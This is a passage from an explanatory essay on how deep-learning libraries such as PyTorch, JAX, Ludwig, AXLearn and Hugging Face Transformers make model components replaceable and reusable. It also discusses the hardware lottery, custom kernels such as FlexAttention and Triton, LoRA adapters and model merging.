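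A single backward run gives both gradients, and one run would still be enough for a million inputs. This typically takes two to three times as many operations as the original calculation. In a test by Baydin and colleagues with 50 variables, it took about twice as long as evaluating the function, while nudging each variable took 29 times as long as evaluating the function. The main drawback is memory use, because the library has to keep intermediate results until the backward run uses them.

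Suppose somebody now replaces $\sin x_2$ with $x_2^2$. The library already has the rule for squares, so nobody has to derive anything again. The rule gives a derivative of 10 here, and the gradient for $x_2$ becomes $2-10=-8$. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is the same procedure applied to a network's loss, so researchers can change one layer and still get correct gradients for all the others.

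### One layer replaced by another

PyTorch has a class called `Module` for parts that contain weights. A module's constructor creates the weights, and its `forward` method turns an input into an output. The code below defines the feed-forward network of a Transformer block and then a gated version, SwiGLU, which is one of the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. `Block` stands for a class that adds the residual connections and normalisation.

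```python
class FeedForward(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width, inner):
        super().__init__()
        self.widen = nn.Linear(width, inner)
        self.narrow = nn.Linear(inner, width)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.narrow(F.relu(self.widen(x)))

class GatedFeedForward(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width, inner):
        super().__init__()
        self.widen = nn.Linear(width, inner)
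        self.gate = nn.Linear(width, inner)
        self.narrow = nn.Linear(inner, width)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.narrow(F.silu(self.gate(x)) * self.widen(x))

# Before
block = Block(attention, FeedForward(512, 2048))

# After
block = Block(attention, GatedFeedForward(512, 1365))
```

Once the new class exists, the swap takes one line of code. Both layers take and return vectors of 512 entries, so the rest of the block can stay the same. The gated version has three matrices instead of two, but its narrower inner layer keeps the total at about 2.1 million weights.

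Modules can contain other modules. When a layer becomes an attribute of a block, PyTorch registers it as part of that block. Calling `block.parameters()` then collects the weights from every level, so the optimiser gets the new gate's weights without anyone adding them to a list.

Without the library, the researcher would first need the derivatives of the gated layer. Let $a$ be the gate's output, $u$ the widened vector, and $\delta$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above for the product of $\text{silu}(a)$ and $u$. Then

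$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\delta\odot\text{silu}(a),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\delta\odot u\odot\sigma(a)\bigl(1+a(1-\sigma(a))\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $\text{silu}(a)=a\,\sigma(a)$. The researcher would then have to turn these into gradients for three matrices, add up the two contributions to the layer's input, and write GPU programs for the forward and backward runs. The code that updates and saves the weights would also need to cover the extra matrix.

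PyTorch's modules also suit less standard arrangements. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains one network to make fake images and another to detect them, with a separate loss for each. Paszke and colleagues give each network its own optimiser, which updates only that network's weights.

### From Torch to JAX

These conveniences arrived over many years. Torch had fast CPU and GPU routines and ready-made layers that stored their own parameters. As Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano*, each layer in Torch7 also had its own method for computing gradients. Researchers could therefore easily rearrange existing layers, but they had to write the gradient code for a new one by hand, at least until an add-on package automated this.

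Theano, developed at the University of Montreal from 2008, made new formulas easy to use. Users wrote an expression, and Theano derived its gradient, simplified it and compiled it for a CPU or GPU. It also fixed some numerical problems, for example by replacing $\log(1+x)$ with a version that stays accurate when $x$ is tiny. But users had to define the whole calculation before running any of it, so loops were awkward and errors were hard to trace. Its development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

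*Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014), from Berkeley, made it easier to reuse other people's networks. It separated the description of a model from the code that ran it, so the same description worked on different machines. The Berkeley team also distributed reference models. Keras, released in 2015, ran on top of Theano and let people describe a standard network in fewer lines of code.

PyTorch made experiments with unusual networks easier by running each operation immediately and recording it for the backward pass. Chainer, an earlier library, had already worked this way, but more slowly. This approach let researchers use ordinary Python loops and print intermediate values. Narihira, Alonsogarcia and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Libraries*, give the example of a network that randomly drops layers for each batch of data, which is hard to express if the network's structure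 has to stay fixed.

Google's JAX, released in 2018, differentiates programs written in the style of NumPy and passes them to XLA, a compiler that produces code for different kinds of chip. This made it easier to move programs to new hardware. JAX's main transformations require functions without hidden state, which makes weights and random numbers more awkward to handle than in PyTorch.

*Ludwig* (Molino, Dudin and Miryala, 2019) credits libraries like these with the rapid growth in new network designs over the preceding five years. This is plausible, since researchers no longer had to keep rewriting the same basic parts. But faster chips and larger datasets arrived in the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth came from the software.

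### Choosing parts by name

Ludwig, a toolbox from Uber, lets people choose the parts of a model without programming. A user describes the model in a configuration file, and changing "vgg" to "resnet" in that file replaces one image network with another. Ludwig looks up the name in a registry that links each name to its code. Anyone can add a part by writing code with the required inputs and outputs and registering a name for it.

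Molino and colleagues counted the lines of code needed for four models, including data preparation, training and evaluation. For the other libraries, they averaged the line counts of public programs on GitHub.

| Model | TensorFlow | Keras | PyTorch | Ludwig, default settings | Ludwig, every setting written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN (classifies text) | 406 | 202 | 459 | 8 | 66 |
| Bi-LSTM (classifies text) | 417 | 440 | 323 | 10 | 68 |
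| Tagger (labels each word) | 1,067 | 1,039 | 1,968 | 10 | 68 |
| ResNet (classifies images) | 1,253 | 780 | 479 | 9 | 61 |

The most concise alternative is 15 times as long as a configuration with every setting written out for the tagger, and three to eight times as long for the other three models. They concluded that even such a full configuration is an order of magnitude shorter than the most concise alternative, but this holds only for the tagger.

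The comparison is rough in other ways too, as they acknowledge. Different programmers can use very different numbers of lines to write the same model, and a line in a configuration file is much easier to write than a line of code. Ludwig's own code also contains these models, so most of the lines have moved into the library.

Ludwig saves the most work on models that fit its structure, in which encoders read the inputs, a combiner merges the results and decoders make predictions. A GAN fits this structure badly, and Molino and colleagues admit that changing only its image-generating network would require an entirely new implementation. Much of reinforcement learning is also outside Ludwig's scope, because the model has to interact with an environment while it trains.

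### Subtyping and composition

In the PyTorch example, `Block` received its feed-forward layer from outside. Programmers call this *composition*, which here means building a part from sub-parts that somebody else can choose. If `Block` had instead created an ordinary `FeedForward` in its own constructor, a researcher who wanted the gated version could write a *subtype* of `Block`, a class that inherits its code and overrides one piece. But replacing that one layer would take three new classes, because the class that stacks the blocks would still create the old `Block` and would need its own subtype, as would the model that creates the stack.

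In *AXLearn*, Lee, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe a library that Apple built to avoid this. They argue that almost all machine-learning frameworks rely on subtyping, and illustrate the problem with Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed. Its tutorial adds a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer to a small network by changing four lines. But DeepSpeed's MoE version of the language model Qwen 2 differs from the ordinary version by about 200 lines, not counting the MoE layer.

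In AXLearn, every part has a *config*, an object that lists its settings and contains the configs of its sub-parts. A whole training job is therefore a tree, with the trainer at the root and the model, the data input and the optimiser below it. To switch a model to MoE, a researcher runs a function of about ten lines that goes through these steps:

1. It walks through the tree and looks for configs of feed-forward layers.
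2. It copies the settings of each one it finds into a new MoE config.
3. It puts the MoE config in the old one's place.

AXLearn then builds the model from the altered tree. The code for the Transformer block stays the same because everything specific to MoE is inside the new layer. Lee and colleagues call this *strict encapsulation* and apply it to the network, the data input and the training loop.

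A config can also leave a setting open until its parent supplies it. For example, a feed-forward config can set its inner width to four times the input width without specifying the input width. If the parent block has a width of 512, AXLearn fills in 512 when it builds the layer, and the inner width becomes 2,048. Researchers can therefore move a layer to a model of another size without correcting its dimensions by hand.

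### Counting the lines that change

To compare libraries, Lee and colleagues introduce *LoC-complexity* (LoC means lines of code). It describes how the number of existing lines that must change to add a feature grows with $N$, the number of modules in the codebase, and $M$, the number of variants of the feature.

- $O(1)$ means that the number of changed lines stays constant, however many modules and variants there are.
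- $O(N)$ means that it grows in proportion to the number of modules.
- $O(NM)$ means that it grows with the product of the two, because each new variant can require changes in every module.

In Flax, a library that runs on JAX, the code needed to add rotary position embeddings (RoPE) grows as $O(NM)$, with the number of RoPE variants times the number of models. A programmer has to add the RoPE settings to each model's main configuration and pass them down through every level to the attention layer. This takes at least 30 lines per model for each variant, so one variant would take at least 600 lines across 20 models, and two variants would take at least 2,400 across 40.

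Lee and colleagues estimated the changes for several libraries. Megatron-LM comes from NVIDIA, while Praxis and MaxText are Google libraries that use JAX.

| Library | Existing lines changed for RoPE | Existing lines changed for MoE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed | 320 | 4,000 |
| Megatron-LM | 400 | 20 |
| Flax | 600 | No public example |
| Praxis | 300 | 5 |
| MaxText | 200 | 300 |
| AXLearn | 0 | 0 |

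The 4,000 lines for DeepSpeed come from a short calculation in the paper's appendix. It takes the 200-line difference between the two Qwen models and assumes a codebase with 20 model variants:

$$20\times200=4{,}000$$

AXLearn's figures of zero count only changes to existing interfaces. They exclude the code for the new layer and the function of about ten lines that makes the swap.

These figures are weaker evidence than measurements of real edits would be. Lee and colleagues both built AXLearn and chose the metric. They also couldn't publish the details of Apple's code, so they assumed a codebase with 20 model variants and 10 kinds of attention. LoC-complexity favors AXLearn's design because it ignores the work of creating and learning the interfaces that make later changes unnecessary.

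Line counts can also overstate the effort. Many of DeepSpeed's 4,000 lines would be near-copies, which take little time to write, although someone has to maintain them. Hugging Face, whose library is among the most widely used for language models, repeats code on purpose.

The table still shows that a library can be easy to extend with one method and hard to extend with another. Megatron-LM needs 20 times as many changes for RoPE as for MoE, and Praxis needs 60 times as many. In Praxis, the MoE layer is largely a replaceable part, but each attention layer contains settings for particular kinds of RoPE.

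Apple's own use of AXLearn is more concrete evidence, though it comes from the same team. Engineers have used the ten-line function to add MoE to more than 1,000 experiments. The team also started with Flax's *checkpointer*, the part that saves a model's progress. When the team later replaced it to support Apple's own storage, researchers didn't have to change any of their code.

Easy replacement can cause unintended changes. A function that replaces every matching layer may also replace one the researcher had forgotten, and a change meant for one experiment can affect others. Ordinary tests may miss this because the program still runs and only the training behaves slightly differently. AXLearn therefore writes out the full settings of important experiments as readable text and stores them with the code, so reviewers can see which experiments a change has altered.

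### What the design costs in speed

PyTorch's developers were willing to lose 10% of speed for a much simpler library, but not 100%. How AXLearn's speed compares with Megatron-LM's depends on the size of the model. On NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, a training step for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights took 7.8 seconds in Megatron-LM and 9.2 seconds in AXLearn, or 18% longer. With the 7-billion-weight version, AXLearn was faster, taking 1.4 seconds compared with 1.7 for Megatron-LM.

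Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for Megatron-LM's lead on the larger model. XLA's support for GPUs was still fairly new, and they expect later work to close the gap. Megatron-LM's figures also came from NVIDIA's own machines, while connections between machines in a public cloud are often slower than advertised. If they are right, the modular interfaces don't directly slow the model down, though Apple chose XLA partly because it wanted modularity. The team started with PyTorch in 2021 but had to rewrite layers to support different ways of dividing a model among chips, and those changes affected other modules. XLA can insert the communication between chips automatically, which keeps that code out of the layers.

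In return, the same AXLearn model code runs on GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, while Megatron-LM runs only on GPUs. Where the compiler's code for attention is too slow, AXLearn can replace it with a version written by hand for each type of chip.

### Why a matching interface isn't enough

Two layers can have the same input and output shapes and still need different networks around them. One reason is initialisation, the choice of starting weights. To show how little code a custom layer needs, Paszke and colleagues write a linear layer that draws its starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If it receives 512 independent inputs of typical size 1, its outputs have a typical size of about $\sqrt{512}\approx23$. PyTorch's built-in linear layer starts with much smaller weights, so its outputs would have a typical size of about 0.6. Either layer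 would run in the same code, but the custom layer's outputs would be nearly 40 times as large.

A replacement can also require a different learning rate. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $w$ as $\frac{h}{2}w^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step changes the weight to

$$w_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta h)\,w$$

If $\eta=0.1$ and $h=5$, each step halves the weight, so it goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and approaches the minimum at zero. If a new layer raises $h$ to 30, the same learning rate takes the weight from 1 to −2 to 4 to −8, and training breaks down. The new layer might work better than the old one if the learning rate were lowered to 0.02. Real optimisers are less fragile, but they don't remove the problem, which may partly explain HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion weights.

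Numerical precision causes similar trouble. Training with 16-bit numbers uses less memory and is faster. In tests by Narihira and colleagues at Sony, it cut the training time of an image network from 23.3 hours to 7.4. But the smallest positive number in the usual 16-bit format is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so a gradient of $2\times10^{-8}$ becomes zero. The training code can prevent this by multiplying the loss by 8, which makes every gradient eight times as large, and dividing the gradients by 8 before updating the weights. But if a new layer produces a gradient of 10,000, the same factor raises it to 80,000, above the format's maximum of 65,504. Sony's library can detect such overflows and reduce the factor automatically. The factor applies to the whole network, so one new layer can force a change that affects all the others.

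Some layers also need to pass on information that doesn't fit the usual interface. An MoE layer, for example, often adds a penalty to the loss to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. In MaxText, the trainer's loss functions contain MoE-specific code for this penalty, so someone who changes the layer may have to change the trainer too. AXLearn instead has a general side channel. When one module calls another, AXLearn opens a store for the called module's extra outputs and passes them up to the caller when the call ends.

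Large models add a complication because their weights don't fit on one chip. A feed-forward layer with an inner width of 2,048 can be divided among four chips, each handling 512 of the inner entries. Each chip computes a partial result for every output, and the chips add these together. An MoE layer with 128 experts might instead place 32 experts on each chip. Each token then travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. If the router sends most tokens to experts on one chip, the other three wait. The two layers accept and return vectors of the same size, but they need different communication and can slow down for different reasons.

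Software can catch some of these problems without running the training program. AXLearn, for example, can compile a program meant for thousands of chips on one ordinary computer and report whether it would run out of memory. But a learning rate that is too high for the new layer shows up only during training.

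## What do researchers reuse, and what do libraries discourage?

Libraries make layers easy to replace, but this doesn't show how researchers reuse each other's work. In *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this reuse in 55,997 PyTorch projects on GitHub.

They started with 78,243 projects that mentioned PyTorch in their name or topics. They then removed tutorials, projects without any neural-network modules and the least active or worst maintained 5%. For each remaining project they collected every tagged release, or the current code if it had none, which gave 93,647 versions. A class counted as a module if it inherited from PyTorch's `Module`, as the `FeedForward` class shown earlier does.

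To find copies, their software removed comments and blank space from each module, gave the variables standard names and replaced numbers and strings with placeholders. It then computed a *hash*, a short code that is practically unique to the resulting text. Modules with the same hash form a family, and if two projects share a family, the later one counts as having reused the earlier one's code. A copy of `FeedForward` would still match the original if someone renamed a variable, but not if they added a gate.

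| Year | Average modules per version | Average lines per module | Average entropy (spread across fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.26 | 49.95 | 0.175 |
| 2020 | 15.76 | 50.57 | 0.265 |
| 2022 | 31.14 | 55.75 | 0.385 |
| 2024 | 62.58 | 46.81 | 0.485 |

Projects grew by adding modules rather than by making them longer. The 2024 average may be too high, because the paper's totals for that year (925,296 modules in 17,155 versions) give about 54 modules per version, which is still more than six times the 2018 figure. A few huge projects could also account for much of the growth. Versions with more than 1,000 modules became much more common from 2022, and a project that includes a copy of a large library gains hundreds of modules at once.

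### Reuse across fields

The entropy column measures how widely modules spread across seven fields, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning. If $p_k$ is the share of a family's modules in field $k$, then the family's entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

If a family has ten copies, all in vision projects, its entropy is 0. With nine in vision and one in language, it is 0.33, and with five in each, it is 0.69. The average entropy over all families rose from 0.157 in 2017 to 0.485 in 2024.

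This evidence that modules are becoming more general is weaker than it looks, because one of the seven fields, "Transformer", is a design rather than a subject. A project can belong to several fields, so a Transformer language model may count under both "Transformer" and "natural language processing". Its modules would then appear in two fields even if they were used only in language research. Those two fields had the largest overlap of any pair in every year from 2019. The overlap between vision and language is more convincing. Modules found in both made up 4.0% of those found in either in 2018, and 9.0% in 2023.

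Of the roughly 126,000 modules that Ren and colleagues sorted by lifespan and number of fields, 68% appeared in a single field and 79% had the shortest lifespan, one year. The main exceptions include `BasicBlock` and `Bottleneck`, two residual blocks designed for image recognition, which people were still copying after eight years. Ren and colleagues suggest that use in many fields indicates a module's quality. It may, but a module that people copy often, for whatever reason, also has more chances to appear in another field or year.

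### What the copies leave out

In the study, 7.6% of the projects call a pretrained model directly. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers often prefer to copy a model's code, probably because this gives them more control over it. Their software detected only calls to eight online collections of models and three tools for running language models, so it would miss weights loaded from a file on disk. Direct calls are also becoming more common, rising from 0.19 per version in 2018 to 0.45 in 2024.

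A more serious limitation is that the hashes can't identify edited copies. If a researcher copies a layer and changes one line, the software counts the result as an original module, even though it combines an old part with a new idea. In projects added in December 2024, 45.2% of the 14,467 modules were original by this measure, and an unknown number of those must be edited copies. Importing a layer from a library doesn't count as copying either, because the layer's code stays in the library. The study also covers only public code, so it can't show how the largest AI companies build their models.

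Even so, more than half of the modules in those new projects matched earlier ones almost exactly. Programmers usually regard this much copying as bad practice, since a mistake in the original has to be fixed in every copy. Researchers may copy code partly because importing it can be difficult. Harris (2020), in *PrototypeML*, complained that PyTorch libraries from outside developers were often monolithic and hard to combine with other code. He proposed a public collection of components with standard interfaces.

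### Why Hugging Face repeats its code

The company Hugging Face has made copying code a policy of its Transformers library, which contains code for more than 400 model designs. Its post *Don't Repeat Yourself* explains that all the code needed to run a model should be in one file. When the post was published, the library contained more than 50 near-copies of the code for attention.

One reason was that nobody knew what the standard version of a part would be a year later. In 2020, a library might reasonably have chosen the attention layer of BERT, an early Transformer for analysing text, as its standard. Other models then added relative positions, divided the text into chunks or handled words and positions separately, and a shared layer would have needed an option for each change. Five on-off options allow 32 combinations, and someone reading the code for one model would have to work out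 which options applied to it.

Copying also protects existing models. A contributor who fixes a mistake in one file can't break 100 other models, and a reviewer has only one model to check. Published designs rarely change, so developers don't often need to make the same change in every copy. When a newer model reused a part unchanged, the company's tools relied on a comment beginning "Copied from" to keep the two versions identical.

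The policy works badly for a method that applies to many models at once. The Performer, for example, approximates attention with computation that grows only linearly with the length of the text. Adding it would have meant changing every existing model or creating more than 100 new files, so Hugging Face left it out. LoC-complexity measures this kind of extra work.

The copies also became too much to maintain. By 2025, one short function for rotary position embeddings appeared in more than 70 files. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes a compromise in which a contributor writes a short "modular" file specifying which parts come from existing models and what is different. The file for the language model GLM takes its feed-forward network from Phi-3 and its attention from Llama, with a change to the final matrix. A program then expands the modular file into a complete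 model file, which users can read and edit as before.

Before this change, the code that people had to maintain grew by about 362 lines a day. It now grows by about 25 lines a day, counting only the modular files. The full files still exist, but nobody has to maintain them by hand.

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced the first release candidate of version 5 in December. The new version keeps one file per model, containing the simplest form of attention, and moves faster implementations into a shared interface. Users choose between them with a setting, so developers no longer have to change every model to add a new implementation. They could probably now add a method like the Performer this way.

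Version 5 also drops support for TensorFlow and Flax, leaving PyTorch as the only framework. Cuenca (2026) reports in *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers* that this saved 231,000 lines of code. In *Philosophy*, part of the version 5 documentation, Hugging Face still tells developers to keep a model's specific behaviour in its own file.

Modular files make some designs easier to add to the library than others. A model that resembles Llama needs only a few lines of code, while one with an unfamiliar structure needs a full file. Once a model is in the library, popular programs for running language models can use it too. Researchers can still try something different, but these conveniences give them a reason to stay close to existing designs.

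### The trouble with capsules

Speed can be a stronger reason to reuse existing building blocks. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argued that engineers were getting better at running kinds of model that were five years old, while making new ideas harder to explore. They had met this problem while working on *capsule networks*, a design for recognising images.

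A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, such as how strongly part of a picture resembles an eye. Towards Data Science's *Demystifying “Matrix Capsules with EM Routing”* explains that a capsule also outputs a 4 × 4 matrix, called its *pose*, with spatial information such as how the eye is turned. Each capsule uses its pose $M_i$ and a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ to predict the pose of a larger object $j$, such as a face:

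$$V_{ij}=M_iW_{ij}$$

The network then compares these predictions. If the predictions from an eye and a nose place a face in almost the same position, but the prediction from an ear places it somewhere else, the network gives more weight to the eye and the nose. This step is called *routing by agreement*.

A capsule's connection multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications instead of the one in an ordinary connection. Capsules were also hard to run efficiently because deep-learning libraries get their speed from *kernels*, programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Engineers spend a great deal of time tuning the kernels for common operations, and each kernel requires its data in a particular order in memory. There were excellent kernels for ordinary convolution, but none for a convolution in which every multiplication involves two small matrices.

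The easiest and fastest solution in both PyTorch and TensorFlow was to rearrange the data until existing kernels could process it. According to Barham and Isard, this meant copying and moving about 100 times as much data as the calculation required. They also tried compilers that generate new kernels. One, Tensor Comprehensions, found a kernel faster than a hand-written one, but the search took about 17 minutes, and a complete network needs many kernels. In another test, on an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching.

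They thought the problem reinforced itself. For example, they wanted to refer to a tensor's dimensions by name, such as "height" or "channel", instead of by position. Designers of programming tools had trouble offering this because kernels were written for a fixed order. Kernel writers had little reason to support anything else, since no popular tool required it.

However, capsules may have had other problems. Two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang, made training 2.2 times as fast in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018). Later, *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) disputed the claim that capsules are more robust than convolutional networks. Poor tools made capsules harder to study, but better tools might only have led researchers to abandon them sooner.

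### The hardware lottery

Chips have the same effect on a larger scale. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field took neural networks seriously only about two decades later. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Researchers later began using graphics chips (GPUs), originally designed for games and films. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

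The available software also made neural networks harder to build than rule-based systems. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Anyone building a neural network usually had to write it in a lower-level language.

Hooker makes a good case that hardware can delay an important idea for decades. But neural networks also lacked data in the 1980s, when the large collections of labelled images they later learned from didn't exist. And although we can easily find good ideas that eventually succeeded, we have almost no way to count those still waiting for suitable hardware. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have done better on different hardware.

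She expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore concentrated on operations that were already popular. For example, researchers can often remove most of a network's weights without much loss of accuracy, but the chips of the time ran the reduced network no faster if the remaining weights were scattered irregularly. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, could exploit missing weights only in a fixed pattern of two in every four.

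*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about today's chips, which may favour Transformers over text-diffusion models. Text-diffusion models produce a whole passage and then improve it over several steps, instead of adding one token at a time. But many of them are built from Transformer blocks, so hardware designed for Transformers helps them too.

Researchers can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends designing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, since this gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But few research groups can risk designing for a chip that may never appear, and most need algorithms that work on the hardware they already have.

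### Making unusual parts fast

Mamba's developers solved this problem by writing their own kernel. Their next version, Mamba-2, used a simpler update rule that could run mostly as matrix multiplications, and they reported that the new layer was two to eight times as fast. A competitor to attention could therefore succeed on chips that suited Transformers, but its designers had to change its mathematics to suit those chips.

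Most researchers can't write a fast GPU kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. *Triton*, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets them write one in a language based on Python. The programmer describes what happens to a small block of data, and the compiler handles much of the memory management and scheduling. OpenAI said a Triton program of fewer than 25 lines could multiply matrices as fast as NVIDIA's library.

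*FlexAttention*, which the PyTorch team introduced in 2024, is easier to use but covers only attention. It solves a memory problem. For a text of 8,000 tokens, attention compares 64 million pairs, so one table of scores takes up 128 megabytes at two bytes each, and a layer may need dozens of these tables. A hand-written kernel called FlashAttention avoids storing the full table by working through it in small pieces. But researchers who wanted to change the scores used to have to modify that kernel or go back to the slow method. With FlexAttention, they write the change as a short function:

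```python
def prefer_nearby(score, batch, head, query, key):
    return score - 0.1 * (query - key)

output = flex_attention(q, k, v, score_mod=prefer_nearby)
```

This function lowers the scores of tokens further back in the text, and PyTorch compiles it into a kernel that works in small pieces. In the PyTorch team's tests, FlexAttention reached 90% of the speed of FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 85% in the backward pass. Most researchers would accept this loss of speed to avoid writing a kernel.

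FlexAttention's interface lets researchers change attention scores before the softmax or exclude some tokens, but not replace the softmax itself. Softpick and Sigmoid Attention, which Zhao and colleagues tested, both replace it, so running them at full speed still requires a separate kernel.

New chips can also bring back the speed gap between general tools and hand-written code. In 2026, FlashAttention-4 reported that on NVIDIA's B200 chip, its kernel was up to 2.7 times as fast as one written in Triton. The kernel was designed around details of that chip. For example, the chip's speed at matrix multiplication had improved much more than its speed at computing the exponentials that softmax needs. Coding agents may make such kernels easier to write, but an unusual method will still be slower until a person or program has written one for it.

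### Is the Transformer better, or just better supported?

Ren and colleagues found that Transformer modules became some of the most copied. We would expect this if the Transformer had a better design, better tools, or both, so we can't tell from its popularity which explanation is right.

Comparisons at equal computation are more informative. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM by arithmetic operations rather than hours, so the LSTM wasn't penalised for running slowly on a GPU. The Transformer still performed better, which is good evidence that replacing the LSTM was justified, though better tuning might narrow the gap.

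The evidence that the Transformer is better than newer designs is much weaker. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, a hybrid of attention and Mamba beat a pure Transformer with the same amount of computation. If developers keep choosing pure Transformers despite results like this, one likely reason is that existing kernels and libraries support them, and another is caution about an expensive training run.

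Tools can decide such a contest even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose design A needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain loss, and design B needs only 80. A's kernels use 60% of the chip's maximum speed, while B's use 20%. Training time is then proportional to

$$\frac{100}{0.6}\approx167\quad\text{for A},\qquad\frac{80}{0.2}=400\quad\text{for B}$$

A research group would be right to choose A. If better kernels let B reach 50% of the chip's maximum speed, its time would fall to 160 and it would be faster than A, but perhaps nobody will want to write them for a design that looks more than twice as slow. Papers that propose a new layer could make this easier to see by reporting the layer's computation, its running time and the share of the chip's maximum speed it reaches.

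Some advantages on a GPU aren't due to luck, though. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and since then most gains have come from doing more calculations at once. A method that can process all the tokens in a text in parallel would probably suit most chips that engineers could have built instead of GPUs.

Researchers can also separate the two explanations by studying what happens after a new tool is released. When FlexAttention makes a neglected kind of attention fast, they can check whether more projects adopt it and whether it improves their models. If both happen, the old tools were probably limiting its use. If people try it and give it up, the idea was probably weak. Ren and colleagues' method of dating copies could help with such a study if it also recognised edited copies. The cleanest test would give several designs equal budgets for tuning and for writing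 kernels, but that would mean paying engineers to optimise designs that may turn out to be worse.

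## Can trained components be reused and combined?

A researcher who copies a layer's code still has to train the layer. Reusing trained weights would save that work. It would also be closer to assembling an intelligence from parts, because the weights hold what a network has learned.

Weights are harder to reuse than code because each layer is trained to work with the particular numbers the earlier layers produce. That is why the twin networks described earlier couldn't exchange layers. Averaging their weights fails too. Their hidden values were 3 and 1 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other, so the average is 2 and 2. Their output weights average to 0.5 and 0.5, so the averaged network returns 2, although both original networks return 5.

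Most current methods avoid this problem by starting every component from the same pretrained *base model*. Developers *fine-tune* copies of it, which means they train each copy further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The copies usually stay close enough to the base that their units keep the same order and roughly the same meaning.

### Small additions to a frozen model

An adapter adds a few new weights to a base model and leaves the old ones frozen. The most common kind is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces a matrix $W$ with

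$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

where $r$, the *rank*, is much smaller than $d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. In the language model Llama 7B, for example, an attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 32, the adapter for that matrix has

$$2\times4{,}096\times32=262{,}144$$

weights, about 1.6% as many. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so a developer can add it to the matrix permanently, at no cost in speed, or subtract it again later. The restriction is that it can change the layer's output in only 32 independent directions out of 4,096.

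Adapters are small enough to share easily, but they depend on the exact model weights they were trained with. There is no reason to expect an adapter for Llama 7B to be useful in another model, even one with matrices of the same size.

### Adding up what two models learned

*Model merging* goes further. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define it as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. The simplest method is *task arithmetic*. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $i$, then the *task vector* is the difference between them, and the merged model adds several such vectors to the base:

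$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ set how strongly each task counts. *Interference* occurs when two tasks need different changes to the same weight. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. Maths examples have inputs like (1, 1, 0) and code examples have inputs like (0, 1, 1), so both use the middle weight.

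| Change to the three weights | Effect on a maths example | Effect on a code example |
|---|---|---|
| Maths vector (0.6, 0.5, 0) | 1.1 (correct) | 0.5 |
| Code vector (0, −0.4, 0.7) | −0.4 | 0.3 (correct) |
| Sum (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| TIES merge (0.6, 0.5, 0.7) | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The sum gets both tasks wrong. *TIES*, a popular method for reducing interference, deletes the smallest entries of each vector, adds up the remaining changes to each weight, and discards any change whose sign is opposite to the total's. In the example, no entry is small enough to delete. The changes to the middle weight add up to +0.1, so TIES keeps the +0.5 from maths and discards the −0.4 from code. Maths is now exactly right, but code is further off than before. *DARE*, another method, deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, doubling them if it keeps half. Fewer weights then receive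 changes from both tasks.

These refinements have done surprisingly badly on language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) covers four model families, twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and every fine-tuned version that went into the merge. TIES and several newer methods did not improve the models, and made them worse without careful tuning. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found a similar ranking when they gave an unrelated adapter a 10% share in a merge. On one 14-billion-weight model, plain averaging kept 85% of the behaviour that the original adapter had learned, and TIES kept 66%.

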